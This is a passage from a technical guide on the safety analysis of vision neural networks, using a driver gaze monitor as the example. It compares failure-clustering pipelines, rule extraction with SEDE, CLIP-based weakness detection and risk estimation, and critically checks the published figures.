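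K-means handles small groups worst because of how it chooses the number of clusters. Giving a small group its own centre barely reduces the total distance between images and centres, so the group usually ends up inside a larger one. DBSCAN is more likely to label a small group as noise. The engineer then has the images on file but still doesn't know about the condition, which remains in area 3 of ISO 21448.

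It is unclear whether 5% is also the limit in a real project, because DBSCAN needs a certain number of close neighbours rather than a certain share of the set. No scenario in these experiments had more than 90 images. Among the gaze network's 5,371 failures, 200 similar images would make up only 3.7%, yet they might form a dense cluster. Eight images in a set of 216 have the same share but could easily be labelled as noise. It is therefore worth looking through the noise images, or rerunning DBSCAN on them with a lower MinPts.

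### Failures that nobody injected

The researchers also ran the pipelines on original failures of the gaze, closed-eye and head-pose networks. They used the simulator settings to define the scenarios, such as a gaze near one of the eight sector borders. VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN reached 100% coverage and 87% purity. HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity, 92%, with 91% coverage.

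These coverage figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the criterion was weaker. A cluster now counted as covering whichever scenario had the most images in it, even if those images made up far less than 90% of the cluster. In a cluster of ten images, four near one sector border would be enough if no other scenario had more. This makes it much easier for a pipeline that produces many small clusters to reach 100%.

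The test also left out every failure that the researchers could not assign to a scenario in advance. This removed 434 of the 5,371 gaze failures and 715 of the 1,580 head-pose failures, although engineers most need clustering for unexplained failures. For the closed-eye network, 279 of the 283 remaining images belonged to the same scenario, so almost any grouping would have looked pure.

Even so, the strong result for heatmaps makes sense. An eye gazing just to one side of a sector border looks much like any other eye, but the network responds to it differently, and a heatmap records that response.

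### How many clusters an engineer has to inspect

High coverage came with many clusters to inspect. On the altered images, VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN produced 174 clusters for 28 of the 29 scenarios, about six for each scenario it found. The head-pose network accounted for 77 of them. These counts include only clusters that capture an altered condition, so engineers on a real project would have more to inspect.

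| Pipeline | Clusters | Scenarios found | Clusters per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, no reduction, K-means | 19 | 17 | 1.1 |
| Xception, UMAP, DBSCAN | 97 | 25 | 3.9 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 161 | 29 | 5.6 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 174 | 28 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-50, no reduction, HDBSCAN | 284 | 24 | 11.8 |

The figure of 17 for K-means is doubtful. The coverage percentages in the appendix imply that the same pipeline covers 23 scenarios. A cluster can be 90% pure for only one scenario, so 19 clusters cannot cover 23, and the two figures cannot describe the same set of clusters.

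The researchers estimate that inspecting the 174 clusters takes 91% less work than inspecting every image. They assume that an engineer can inspect an animation of a whole cluster as quickly as a single image. If the engineer looks at five images per cluster, the number recommended in SAFE's user study, they inspect up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, and the saving drops to about 56%. Redundant clusters are quick to recognise when they are pure, and having to merge six clusters of dark faces is less harmful than missing the only cluster of half-hidden pupils.

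### Choosing a method

The situation of the project largely decides which pipeline to use:

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The supplier does not give access to the network | VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN |
| Noise, blur, poor light or a camera fault is a likely cause | VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN |
| Engineers can open the network, and many failures lie near the border between two classes | HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN, in addition to VGG-16 |
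| There is little time for inspection | Xception, UMAP and DBSCAN, at some cost in coverage |
| A team wants a first overview of the most common problems | VGG-16 and K-means, but never as the only analysis |

Extracting the VGG-16 features takes only minutes, so it is practical to run two methods. A condition that appears in the clusters of both is a good place to start. According to its published description, the downloadable SAFE tool still uses PCA instead of the best-performing pipeline's UMAP, so a team that wants UMAP has to add it.

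With any algorithm, a cluster shows only that many failing images look alike. Images that the network interpreted correctly may look the same. Suppose 300 failures show a head turned to the left, and the test set contains 30,000 such images. The network then fails on 1% of them, which is below its overall failure rate of 4%. Engineers should compare each cluster with similar images from the whole test set before they call its common feature an unsafe condition.

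SAFE and the comparison come from largely the same research group, and the four ImageNet networks date from 2014 to 2017. The later steps only need a list of numbers per image, so a team can try a newer image model without changing anything else. Published scores for other networks are a weak guide to which model will work best on the team's own images, but the team can easily repeat the injection test. It takes images that its network interprets correctly, darkens them until the network fails, mixes 80 of them with the real failures, and checks whether some cluster consists of at least 90% dark images. It then repeats the test with 40, 20, 10 and 5 dark images, and with a small local change such as a partly covered pupil. The smallest group that still gets its own cluster shows how rare a condition can be before the analysis misses it, and an assessor can ask for that number.

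## Inspecting clusters to find the unsafe condition

Next, someone has to describe what the images in each failure cluster have in common. This description is a guess at an unsafe condition until a test confirms it, and published evidence suggests that such guesses are often wrong.

### An inspection procedure

1. Draw five images at random from the cluster and write down what they have in common, before looking at the network's answers.
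2. Go through the rest of the cluster quickly and estimate how many images fit the description.
3. Look at the network's answers, the labels and any simulator settings, and correct the description if necessary. Keep both versions.
4. Search the whole test set for images that fit the description, including those that the network interpreted correctly. Compare the failure rate on them with the overall rate.
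5. Ask a second person to repeat the first step with a new draw, without seeing the first description. If the two descriptions differ, check both.
6. If neither person finds anything, record the cluster as unexplained, with its size and some sample images.

The random draw of five comes from the SAFE study. The quick look at the rest uses the HUDD and SAFE tools, which turn each cluster into an animation. At 100 images a minute, the speed Fahmy and colleagues chose, viewing all 5,371 gaze failures takes about 54 minutes.

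Hiding the network's outputs at first is ordinary good practice, because an engineer who knows that the network classified a gaze as "top centre" will tend to look for something that makes an eye appear to look up. Labels can also influence what engineers look for. Fahmy and colleagues printed the gaze angle on each image, which makes a gaze near a sector border easy to notice but may draw attention away from a drooping eyelid. Engineers still need the angles in step 3, because nobody can tell 68 degrees from 75 by eye.

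Steps 4 and 5 are meant to address problems found in a study of slice discovery, but the study did not test these steps as remedies. Recording unexplained clusters is also good practice. Fahmy and colleagues mention "spurious clusters", which contain diverse images without a clear common cause, but consider them only when choosing images for retraining. In a safety analysis, such a cluster is an open item, because the failures are real and their trigger is unknown.

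### The study behind the five images

Fahmy and colleagues had assumed five images per cluster are enough. Attaoui and colleagues tested this with 19 PhD students from the universities of Luxembourg and Ottawa. Each student answered three online questions, which showed 5, 10 and 15 random images. Each question used a cluster from a different network. The students picked the common feature from a list of prepared sentences, such as "The eyes are looking middle centre". They could tick several sentences or "None of the above". An answer was correct if it matched the cause the researchers had derived from the simulator settings.

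| Images shown | All answers correct | Gaze | Closed eyes | Head pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 80% | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 84% | 88% | 83% | 83% |
| 15 | 74% | 67% | 86% | 67% |

With 19 students, 89% means 17 correct answers and 74% means 14. The researchers suspect that a larger sample is harder to examine and contains more images that don't fit. But the difference between 5 and 15 images was not statistically significant (p = 0.4), so it may be due to chance.

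This study does not demonstrate that five images are sufficient, although *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* later cites it as "demonstrating" this. Its score of 17 out of 19 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 67% to 99%, at 95% confidence, and all the images were computer renderings.

The bigger problem is that the students chose causes from a list, which is easier than thinking of them, and the list contained only causes that the researchers already had in mind. For example, it did not mention the white teeth in two of HUDD's head-pose clusters. Experienced engineers may well do better than the students, as Attaoui and colleagues expect, but they will not have a list on a real project.

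A sample of five images can also miss a second cause in the same cluster. If a tenth of the images have a different cause from the rest, a random draw of five has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none of them, and a draw of 15 has about a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵). The quick look at the whole cluster in step 2 is meant to catch these images.

### How often people's descriptions are right

The SAFE study tested whether people recognise a shared feature, but not whether the network really does worse on images with that feature. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* for *slice discovery* algorithms, which look for groups of similar images, or slices, with a high error rate. Unlike a failure cluster, a slice can also contain images that the network got right.

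The network in this study detected objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, which showed airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. For each slice, they saw the top 20 images, with red borders around the failures. They also saw the network's accuracy on these images and on all images of the same object, along with 40 random images of the object for context. They then described, in their own words, a group on which the network does worse.

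To check a description, the researchers collected up to 40 images that matched it and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a general sample of the same object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
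| Random failures, for comparison | 35% |
| Slices from PlaneSpot, which uses the network's own activations | 49% |
| Slices from Domino, which uses features from a separate model | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random failures.

Descriptions that fitted their slices well were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of PlaneSpot and Domino slices. High purity therefore makes a cluster easier to describe, but it doesn't show that the description identifies a weakness of the network. Johnson and colleagues suggest that because the algorithms look for errors, they can pick out the few failures from a group of images that the network mostly handles well. HUDD and SAFE receive only failures, so their clusters need the comparison in step 4 at least as much.

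People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the PlaneSpot and Domino slices and all different for 30%. Johnson and colleagues point out that a team can use such disagreement to collect several candidate explanations.

The percentages may not apply to a driver monitor. The participants were students, the photographs showed everyday scenes, and the accuracy on each described group is an estimate from a small sample. The threshold of 20 points would also be too high for the gaze network. A condition that quadruples the network's failure rate from 4% to 16% lowers accuracy by only 12 points, so this test would reject it. A safety project should derive its threshold from the requirement on the network.

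Later work has mostly measured other things. In a user study, *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred but did not check whether their findings were right. In its case studies, which include pedestrians in driving scenes, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) judges slices by how coherent 18 to 20 sampled images look.

Two other papers help with the comparison in step 4. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) responds to Johnson and colleagues' warning with a tool that tries to find all the examples matching a description. *VISLIX* (2025) adds nearby correct detections to each group of failures. Using a language model for the inspection is not yet a safe alternative. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025), the model's explanations were right only about a third of the time, even with a second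 image for comparison.

### A shared feature need not be the cause

Suppose a cluster contains 250 failing images of drivers in sunglasses. The whole test set has 10,000 photographs, and the network fails on 25% of those with sunglasses but on only 4.5% of the others. The comparison in step 4 seems to confirm that sunglasses are the problem. But when the engineers also separate the images by light, they get these invented figures:

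| | Low sun | Other light |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 240 failures in 800 images (30%) | 10 failures in 200 images (5%) |
| No sunglasses | 56 failures in 200 images (28%) | 352 failures in 8,800 images (4%) |

Drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is in their eyes, so 240 of the 250 failures happened in low sun. Low sun raises the failure rate by about 24 percentage points, with or without sunglasses, while sunglasses raise it by only one or two points in the same light. If the engineers collected more pictures of drivers wearing sunglasses at noon, they would fix almost nothing, and a driver without sunglasses could still miss a warning at sunset.

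If the network had instead failed on only 4% of the images with low sun and no sunglasses, the unsafe condition would be the combination of low sun and sunglasses rather than either alone, perhaps because the lenses reflect the sun.

This kind of table works only if somebody thought to record the light. An experiment is more reliable, because it varies one feature and holds the rest fixed. A simulator can render a scene twice, with and without sunglasses, while the face, head angle, gaze and light stay the same. Let n be the number of scenes, b the number on which the network fails only with the feature, and c the number on which it fails only without it. Then

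change in failure rate = (b − c) / n

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, shows whether the change could be chance. It calculates (b − c)² / (b + c). If the feature has no effect, this value exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With 500 scenes per experiment, the results might be:

| What changes | b | c | Change in failure rate | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses added, always in low sun | 22 | 14 | +1.6 points | 1.8 |
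| Low sun instead of an overcast sky, never with sunglasses | 130 | 6 | +24.8 points | 113 |

The engineers can now name low sun as the unsafe condition. They cannot rule out a small effect of sunglasses, but measuring one would take many more scenes.

If the simulator has no setting for sunglasses, engineers can draw them onto existing images or photograph the same driver with and without them, a minute apart. Drawn sunglasses may confuse the network merely because they look artificial, so drawing the same glasses with clear lenses is a useful control.

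The cause can also lie outside the part of the picture that the inspector sees. In an example from *VISLIX*, a wider view showed that some misread barrels were in the sidecar of a motorcycle, which probably caused the error. The gaze network receives only the eye region, but its inspectors should also look at the full camera image, which may show where a shadow comes from or that the cropping network cut out the wrong part of the face.

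Engineers can also vary several features in planned combinations. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) does this to tell whether a network fails because it relies on something irrelevant, such as the background, or because its training covered too little of a condition, such as partly hidden objects. The two causes need different corrections, and a correction can have side effects. In one experiment, making the network less sensitive to the background and the direction of light made it far more sensitive to the camera angle. Engineers therefore have good reason to repeat all the experiments after a change, including those on features that caused no trouble before.

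### Sorting the findings

Attaoui and colleagues list four kinds of finding: cases near the border between two classes, gaps in the training set, missing classes, and images that result from poor control of the simulator. Wrong labels and physical limits of the camera can produce clusters too. The following order of checks is a practical suggestion, since each row assumes that the engineers have ruled out the rows above it:

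| Finding | How to recognise it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Two people label the images afresh and agree with the network | Correct the labels and the labelling rule, then repeat the test |
| Unrealistic simulator image | Real drivers never look like this, even in photographs of unusual situations | Improve the simulator, or remove the images and record the reason |
| Missing class | People can see the answer, but no available label fits | Add a class, relabel and retrain |
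| Physical limit of the camera | People cannot see the answer either, using the same image as the network | Change the camera or lighting, add a sensor or limit the use |
| Missing training data | People can see the answer, and the training set has few such images | Collect and label more images, then retrain |

Checking the labels comes first because retraining on wrong ones teaches the network the same mistake. Attaoui and colleagues advise engineers to look for major problems, such as a missing class, before retraining. If retraining doesn't help enough, they suggest changing the network, for example by adding layers.

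A single condition, such as low sun, can need two responses. When low sun casts a shadow across the face, a person can often still see where the driver is looking, so more training images may help. When the sun shines straight into the lens, it can drive every pixel around the eye to the maximum value. The pupil and the eyelid then look identical, and training cannot recover the difference. The engineers should split such a cluster and treat the two parts separately.

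Failures near a sector border are hard to categorize because moving the border only moves the failures. More training images can narrow the band in which the network is unreliable, but some gazes will always be so close to the border that people also disagree about the label.

Some confirmed weaknesses are not unsafe conditions. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* gives the example of a cluster of child seats with bags in them, for a network that monitors seat occupancy. Such bags may be very common, but misreading them leads to false alarms rather than hazards. The engineers should record such a finding and why they did not class it as unsafe.

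## Stating unsafe conditions as rules or attributes

An engineer who has inspected a failure cluster might describe it as "face turned away and in shadow". A colleague would understand this, but two people using the description to count such moments in recorded drives would probably get different numbers. They would agree far more often if the condition were "head turned by more than 60 degrees, with light from an angle above 45 degrees". Testers can also render images that meet this more precise condition, measure the network's failure rate on them, and repeat the measurement after changing the network. The carmaker can estimate how often the condition occurs in real driving.

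The example comes from Fahmy and colleagues, who developed SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) in 2022 to derive such conditions automatically as limits on a simulator's settings. Another approach is to describe each image by attributes from a prepared list, such as "sunglasses: yes", and search for combinations of them on which the network does badly.

### SEDE: reproducing real failures in a simulator

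If the failing images are themselves rendered, like the gaze network's 5,371, the simulator's settings are already known and a program can learn rules from them directly. Photographs have no such record. SEDE therefore makes a simulator imitate them:

1. HUDD groups the failing photographs into clusters.
2. A genetic algorithm called PaiR (Pairwise Replacement) finds settings that produce varied images resembling those in one cluster.
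3. A second search finds, close to each of these images, one on which the network fails.
4. A third search finds, close to each failing image, one that the network interprets correctly.
5. A rule learner called PART works out which settings separate the failing images from the others.

In step 2, SEDE needs a test of whether a rendered image belongs to the cluster. It takes as the cluster's centre the photograph with the smallest average heatmap distance to the rest, and as its radius the distance from there to the farthest photograph. For each rendered image it then calculates

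r = heatmap distance to the centre / radius

An image with r above 1 is outside the cluster and scores r. An image inside is scored by its similarity, which is at most 1, to its nearest neighbour among the other rendered images. Lower scores are better, so PaiR first moves images into the cluster and then spreads them out. It keeps 25 images at a time. While any of them is outside, a new image replaces the worst one if it scores better. Once all 25 are inside, a new image replaces the one most like it if this makes the set more varied.

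The printed formula for similarity subtracts the distance between two sets of settings from 1, but it defines that distance as their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical sets. Identical sets therefore get a similarity of 0, and PaiR would reward near-duplicates if it followed the formula literally. The researchers presumably used the cosine distance, but that is zero whenever one set of settings is a multiple of the other, and settings with large numerical values dominate it. Anyone repeating the work should check the code and rescale the settings first.

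Steps 3 and 4 use a modified version of NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. In step 3, each image from PaiR is a separate objective, and a candidate gets one of these scores for it:

| Candidate image | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Outside the cluster | 3 + r |
| Inside, but closer to another of PaiR's images | 2 + distance to the target image |
| Closest to the target, but the network is correct | 1 + a measure of how certain the network is |
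| Closest to the target, and the network fails | Distance to the target image |

Standard NSGA-II protects the candidates with the best and worst scores on each objective when it reduces the population. The modified version protects only the best, so the closest failing image for each target survives. Step 4 uses a similar score to find images that the network gets right, and these may lie outside the cluster. Pairs of similar images with opposite results help PART find the boundary between failure and success, and make it less likely to pick a coincidental attribute such as eye colour.

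The three searches together took about 80 hours per cluster with IEE's simpler face simulator, which needs 20 seconds per image, and about 400 hours with its more detailed one, which needs 100 seconds. At 400 hours each, eleven clusters would take one machine six months, although searches for different clusters can run in parallel.

### From images to a rule

PART builds part of a decision tree, turns the leaf that covers the most images into a rule, sets those images aside and starts again on the rest. Fahmy and colleagues give this example for a head-pose network, in which the first rule that applies decides:

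1. Head turned by more than 50.34 degrees: failure
2. Head turned by less than 13.34 degrees: correct
3. Head tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30: failure
4. Head tilted by 60 degrees or less: correct
5. Anything else: failure

SEDE converts such a list into one long logical expression, which is worth simplifying by hand before it goes into a safety document. Here the third rule is redundant because the fifth would give the same result. The simplified condition is that the network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned by at least 13.34 degrees and tilted by more than 60 degrees.

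PART leaves out any setting that has the same range in failing and correct images. SEDE adds these settings back, using the lowest and highest values among the failing images. In the example, this adds the condition that the head points upwards by more than 10 degrees. Such a limit describes the range the search covered and may have no influence on the failures. With at most 25 failing images per cluster and up to 23 settings, some ranges will also be narrow by chance. Engineers can test whether a limit matters by varying that setting alone.

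A rule also uses the simulator's units. Both simulators represent light by a lamp's coordinates, which someone has to convert into a sun angle before the carmaker can compare them with recorded drives.

### How much accuracy falls inside the rules

Fahmy and colleagues applied SEDE to two head-pose networks and a landmark network. For each rule they rendered 500 images that satisfied it, and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random rendered images:

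| Network and simulator | Clusters | Rules | Accuracy on random images | Lowest and highest accuracy inside a rule | Average inside the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator (13 settings) | 10 | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% | 50.0% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator (23 settings) | 11 | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 49.2% |
| Landmarks, simple simulator | 10 | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% | 26.0% |

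In their introduction, Fahmy and colleagues write that accuracy drops "up to 80%", meaning percentage points. The largest drop is 80.8 points, from 87.0% to 6.2%. That is 93% of the original accuracy, and the landmark network's drop from 43.2% to 2.0% is an even larger proportion. The average drop is about 30 points over all 26 rules, but only 17 for the landmark network. Accuracy fell significantly for every rule but one.

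The rules thus identify difficult regions of the simulator. It is less certain that they do so for photographs, because Fahmy and colleagues did not test whether photographs that satisfy a rule fail more often than others. The head-pose photographs come with measured head angles, so at least the head-angle part of each rule could be checked. Retraining on images made from the rules did raise accuracy on photographs, by up to 18.65 points, which is indirect evidence that the rules are relevant to photographs too. But all 500 test photographs for the head-pose networks show the same person, so the clusters cannot reveal a weakness that appears only with other faces.

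The experiment also does not show how much of a cluster each rule covers. A rule that matched only a tenth of a cluster's photographs could still have an accuracy of 6.2%. And a rule may be too broad, since the network is right on 79.8% of the images in one region.

### When the simulator has no setting for the cause

PaiR imitated 27 of the 31 clusters, while the two algorithms that Fahmy and colleagues compared it with imitated 26 and 23. All four clusters that PaiR missed involved the simple simulator, and the researchers blame its limited controls. For one of the 27 imitated clusters, the second search found no failing images. The researchers suspect that jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw, caused the failures in that cluster.

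The engineers at least know that five clusters have no rule, and they can go back to inspecting those photographs by eye. It would be worse if the search succeeded for the wrong reason. For example, if everyone in a cluster wears sunglasses and the simulator has none, a deep shadow over the eyes might produce similar heatmaps and also make the network fail. SEDE would then return a rule about the lamp, and 500 more images from the same simulator would seem to confirm it. The best protection is to compare the rendered images with the original photographs to see whether they show the same problem.

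### Searching a list of attributes

A simulator is unnecessary if somebody can label the photographs with the conditions that matter. People are too slow to do this for large datasets, so Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, use CLIP for it. CLIP is a *vision-language model*: it converts both images and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a program can calculate which phrase fits an image best. Their Systematic Weakness Detector works as follows:

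1. Engineers list attributes from the operational design domain, with the possible values of each, such as "clothing: bright or dark".
2. CLIP assigns each object in the test images a value for every attribute.
3. A search algorithm called SliceLine calculates the failure rate for every value and every pair of values.
4. The program corrects these rates for CLIP's mistakes and ranks the groups.

Nine attributes with two values each give 18 single groups and 144 pairs. SliceLine ranks a group that makes up a share s of the data by

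score = 0.95 × (group's failure rate / average failure rate − 1) − 0.05 × (1/s − 1)

The second term penalises small groups heavily. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, it is 4.95, so the score is positive only if the group fails more than six times as often as average. The experiments also excluded any group below 1%. In the gaze network's test set, this cutoff would exclude any condition with fewer than about 1,300 images, including rare combinations such as a head at the simulator's limit with a downward gaze and a nearly closed lid.

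### Correcting for wrong labels

If CLIP puts sunglasses on people who have none, the "sunglasses" group contains many easy images and its failure rate looks too low. Let f₁ be the failure rate among images labelled "sunglasses" and f₀ the rate among those labelled "no sunglasses". Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of these labels that are right, known as their *precision*. Then

true failure rate with sunglasses = [f₁ × q₀ − f₀ × (1 − q₁)] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

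Suppose the network fails on 20% of the first group and 4% of the second, and that 60% of the labels in the first group and 95% in the second are right. The true failure rate for images that belong in the first group is then (0.20 × 0.95 − 0.04 × 0.40) / 0.55 = 32%, well above the 20% observed.

People checked 60 labels for each attribute value to estimate precision for the street and railway images. The formula also assumes that the network fails equally often on objects that CLIP labels correctly and on those it mislabels. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption does not always hold. Darkness or blur, for example, can make both models err on the same object. They derived extra terms for this case but left them out in practice because estimating them would take too much human work.

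Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, using its existing labels for attributes such as hats and beards as the correct answers. The network under test had to recognise that each picture shows a person, and it was right 94.44% of the time. All seven top-ranked groups involved hats, probably because the network treated the hat as the main object. These seven included the six weakest groups according to the correct labels. For women in hats, the correction raised the estimated failure rate from 38% to 61%, closer to the true rate of 69%. For people in hats without beards, it raised the estimate from 33% to 69%, above the true rate of 51%. They argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it, although it can also lead engineers to work on the wrong group first.

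### Weak groups of pedestrians

The more relevant tests concern missed pedestrians. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed small, distant figures, which CLIP and people alike find hard to label, and got these corrected failure rates:

| Dataset and network | Average | Largest of the top five groups | Worst of the top five groups | Recurring attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (road), Faster R-CNN | 5.7% | 12.6%, for 34% of pedestrians | 22.1%, for 14% | Occlusion, skin colour, clothing colour |
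| Cityscapes (road), SETR | 1.5% | 5.9%, for 13% | 10.5%, for 9% | Occlusion, skin colour, clothing colour |
| RailSem19 (railway), Panoptic-FCN | 54% or 64% | 86.6%, for 25% | 100%, for 8% | Age |

The averages follow from the published differences between each group and the whole dataset, but for RailSem19 the two groups give different averages. If 64% is right, the correction for the worst group gave about 110%, which is impossible, so the program must have capped it at 100%.

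That group is also suspect because its weakness concerns age, and only 42% of the RailSem19 pedestrians whom CLIP labelled "young" looked young to the people who checked. Precision reached 99% in other cases, such as "adult" in Cityscapes. CLIP also missed many cases, finding only 23% of the people in bright clothing in Cityscapes. For blur in BDD100k, the two precisions were 71% and 48%, so the formula divides by 0.19. If both were six points lower, which is within the sampling error, it would divide by 0.07 and give a very different answer. An assessor should therefore ask for the precision of every attribute in a reported weakness.

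The Cityscapes test combined training and validation images, so the network had probably been trained on most of them, and the 1.5% figure is likely too optimistic for new streets.

Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran three methods, including Domino, that look for weak groups without a list of attributes. On CelebA, the top groups from these methods overlapped little with the weakest groups from the correct labels. Domino's top groups contained 64% of all failures, too many to identify one cause. But the comparison favours using a list, because it counts only weaknesses that the listed attributes can describe, so a method that found a real weakness outside the list would score lower.

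### Concepts instead of labels: SemaLens

In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose wider uses for models like CLIP under the name SemaLens. One module would measure how well a set of unlabelled images covers the features in the operational design domain. Another would generate test images from written requirements.

A third module would explain failures. Engineers would fit a mapping from the internal values of the network under test to those of CLIP, so that they could check which concepts the network had detected in an image. A network that recognises a truck, for example, should also respond to "metallic" and "rectangular". If the network misreads an image of a truck and its internal values lack these concepts, the fault is probably in the layers that extract features. If the concepts are present, the fault is probably in the layers that turn features into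 an answer.

That paper, a self-described "research idea paper", reports no measurements for any of this. In its one worked example, which concerns monitoring, a rover has to follow a path to a traffic cone, and CLIP checks each image for the path and the cone. Mavridou and colleagues give no error rate for these checks. The figures for CLIP's labels on pedestrians suggest that a project should measure precision separately for each concept before relying on it.

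### Rules over neuron activations

A rule can also refer to the network's neurons. Feature Guided Analysis (FGA) takes images labeled by whether they show some feature, records the activations of one layer, and trains a decision tree to predict the label from these activations. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if neuron 31 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94, the feature is present". These rules are usually right when they apply, but a single rule often misses many images with the feature.

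Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, join several rules with "or". An image can follow only one path through a tree, so the shares of images that the rules find simply add up. If 4,000 images have the feature and two rules find 2,900 and 1,100 of them, the pair finds all 4,000. With the ten best rules for each feature, the averages on new images were:

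| Network | Share found: one rule | Share found: ten rules | Precision: one rule | Precision: ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 59.6% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Lymphoma images, first network | 53.9% | 84.7% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Lymphoma images, second network | 88.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.2% |

These experiments measured whether rules detect a feature and did not look for the causes of failures. The features were also easy, because each was a class the network had learnt to recognise or a group of such classes. The lymphoma labels came from a published network's high-confidence predictions, not from an expert's assessment of each small image patch, which makes high precision easier to reach. Formica and colleagues quote much weaker earlier results for single rules on harder material. With the object detector YOLOv4-Tiny, average precision was 74% and the rules found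 32% of the cases.

Engineers can't use a list of neuron thresholds to estimate how often drivers meet a condition. The list can also get very long. In the digit network, finding about 95% of the cases took nearly 780 thresholds per feature on average. But once engineers have named a condition, such as a half-hidden pupil, they could learn neuron rules for it from rendered images and use them to detect it in unlabelled photographs. They would need to check a sample by hand, because rules learned from rendered images may not work on real ones.

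### What each method needs and misses

| Method | Needs | Can express | Misses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting clusters | Failing images and people's time | Anything a person can see and name | Conditions that people overlook or name wrongly | User studies with students |
| SEDE | Access to the network, a simulator, days of computing per cluster | Numerical limits on simulator settings, in combination | Causes without a setting | Accuracy on rendered images for 26 rules |
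| Systematic Weakness Detector | A list of attributes, a test set, some labels checked by hand | Single attributes and pairs, in the published tests | Unlisted conditions and small groups | Recovery of known weak groups on CelebA; weak groups on three traffic datasets |
| SemaLens | A vision-language model; for explanations, access to the network | Concepts that people can put into words | Concepts that the model recognises poorly | One worked example |
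| Neuron rules | Access to the network, images labelled for the feature | Thresholds that detect a named feature | Features without labels | Precision and share found, on digits and lymphoma images |

A search over a list can find only the conditions that someone put on it. Few engineers would have listed visible teeth, for example, a condition discovered only because a person looked at HUDD's head-pose clusters.

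A project can therefore start with clusters and add each named feature to the attribute list. The attribute search then measures the failure rate on all test images with that feature and shows whether the feature matters more in combination with another. The search returns only a category such as "head turned", but if the simulator has a setting for the feature, SEDE or a series of renderings at different angles can find the angle at which failures become common.

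## Judging the risk of each unsafe condition

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* leaves engineers to estimate, from their knowledge of the vehicle, how likely each unsafe condition is and what harm can follow. They need both estimates because a condition's frequency doesn't determine how much harm it can do. For example, bags in child seats may cause false alarms every day without hurting anyone, while a gaze network that rarely misreads a downward look can still leave an inattentive driver without a warning.

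The same network can produce both kinds of error. If the seat network mistakes a child for a bag, the warning about a child left in a parked car does not sound. A false alarm can also be dangerous if the car acts on it, for example by braking hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there. Engineers therefore need to know which wrong answer the network gives in each condition and how the car responds to it.

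### A worked estimate

Suppose low sun casts a shadow across the driver's face in 0.5% of driving time, and the gaze network fails on 80% of the images taken in that light. These failures add 0.4 percentage points (0.005 × 0.80 = 0.004) to the average failure rate. If the total rate is 4%, eliminating them would lower it only to 3.6%, a change that is easy to miss in an accuracy figure.

The number of missed warnings gives a different picture. All the assumptions in this table are illustrative:

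| Step | Assumption | Result per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|
| The driver looks down for several seconds | 12 times an hour | 12 |
| A shadow lies on his face | 0.5% of these glances | 0.06 |
| No warning sounds | 80% of those | 0.048, or once in 21 hours |
| Something is in the way | 1 time in 1,000 | 0.000048 |
| The driver does not avoid it | 5% of those | 0.0000024 |

The last figure means one collision in about 420,000 hours. If 100,000 cars each drive 300 hours a year, they would have 72 collisions a year. A working warning would not have prevented all of them, so 72 is an upper limit on the harm from this condition. The severity is S3, as in the hazard analysis for the distraction warning.

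If the other failures occur at random, they almost never produce the 11 misses in a row that restart the warning timer. In that case, the shadow causes a tenth of the network's failures but nearly all of the missed warnings.

The second row of the table should give the share of *glances* that happen in low sun, which may differ from the share of driving time. If drivers lower their eyes to avoid the glare, the share could be 2% instead of 0.5%, and every later figure would be four times as high. An average over all drivers can also mislead, since someone who commutes towards the rising sun may drive in low sun on every trip.

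Such estimates help engineers decide which condition to treat first. They do not lower the ASIL, which applies to the hazard as a whole. Otherwise a supplier could divide a hazard into ten conditions that each occur during 0.5% of driving time and rate each one E2 (below 1%), even though together they occur during 5%, which is E3.

### From the test set to the road

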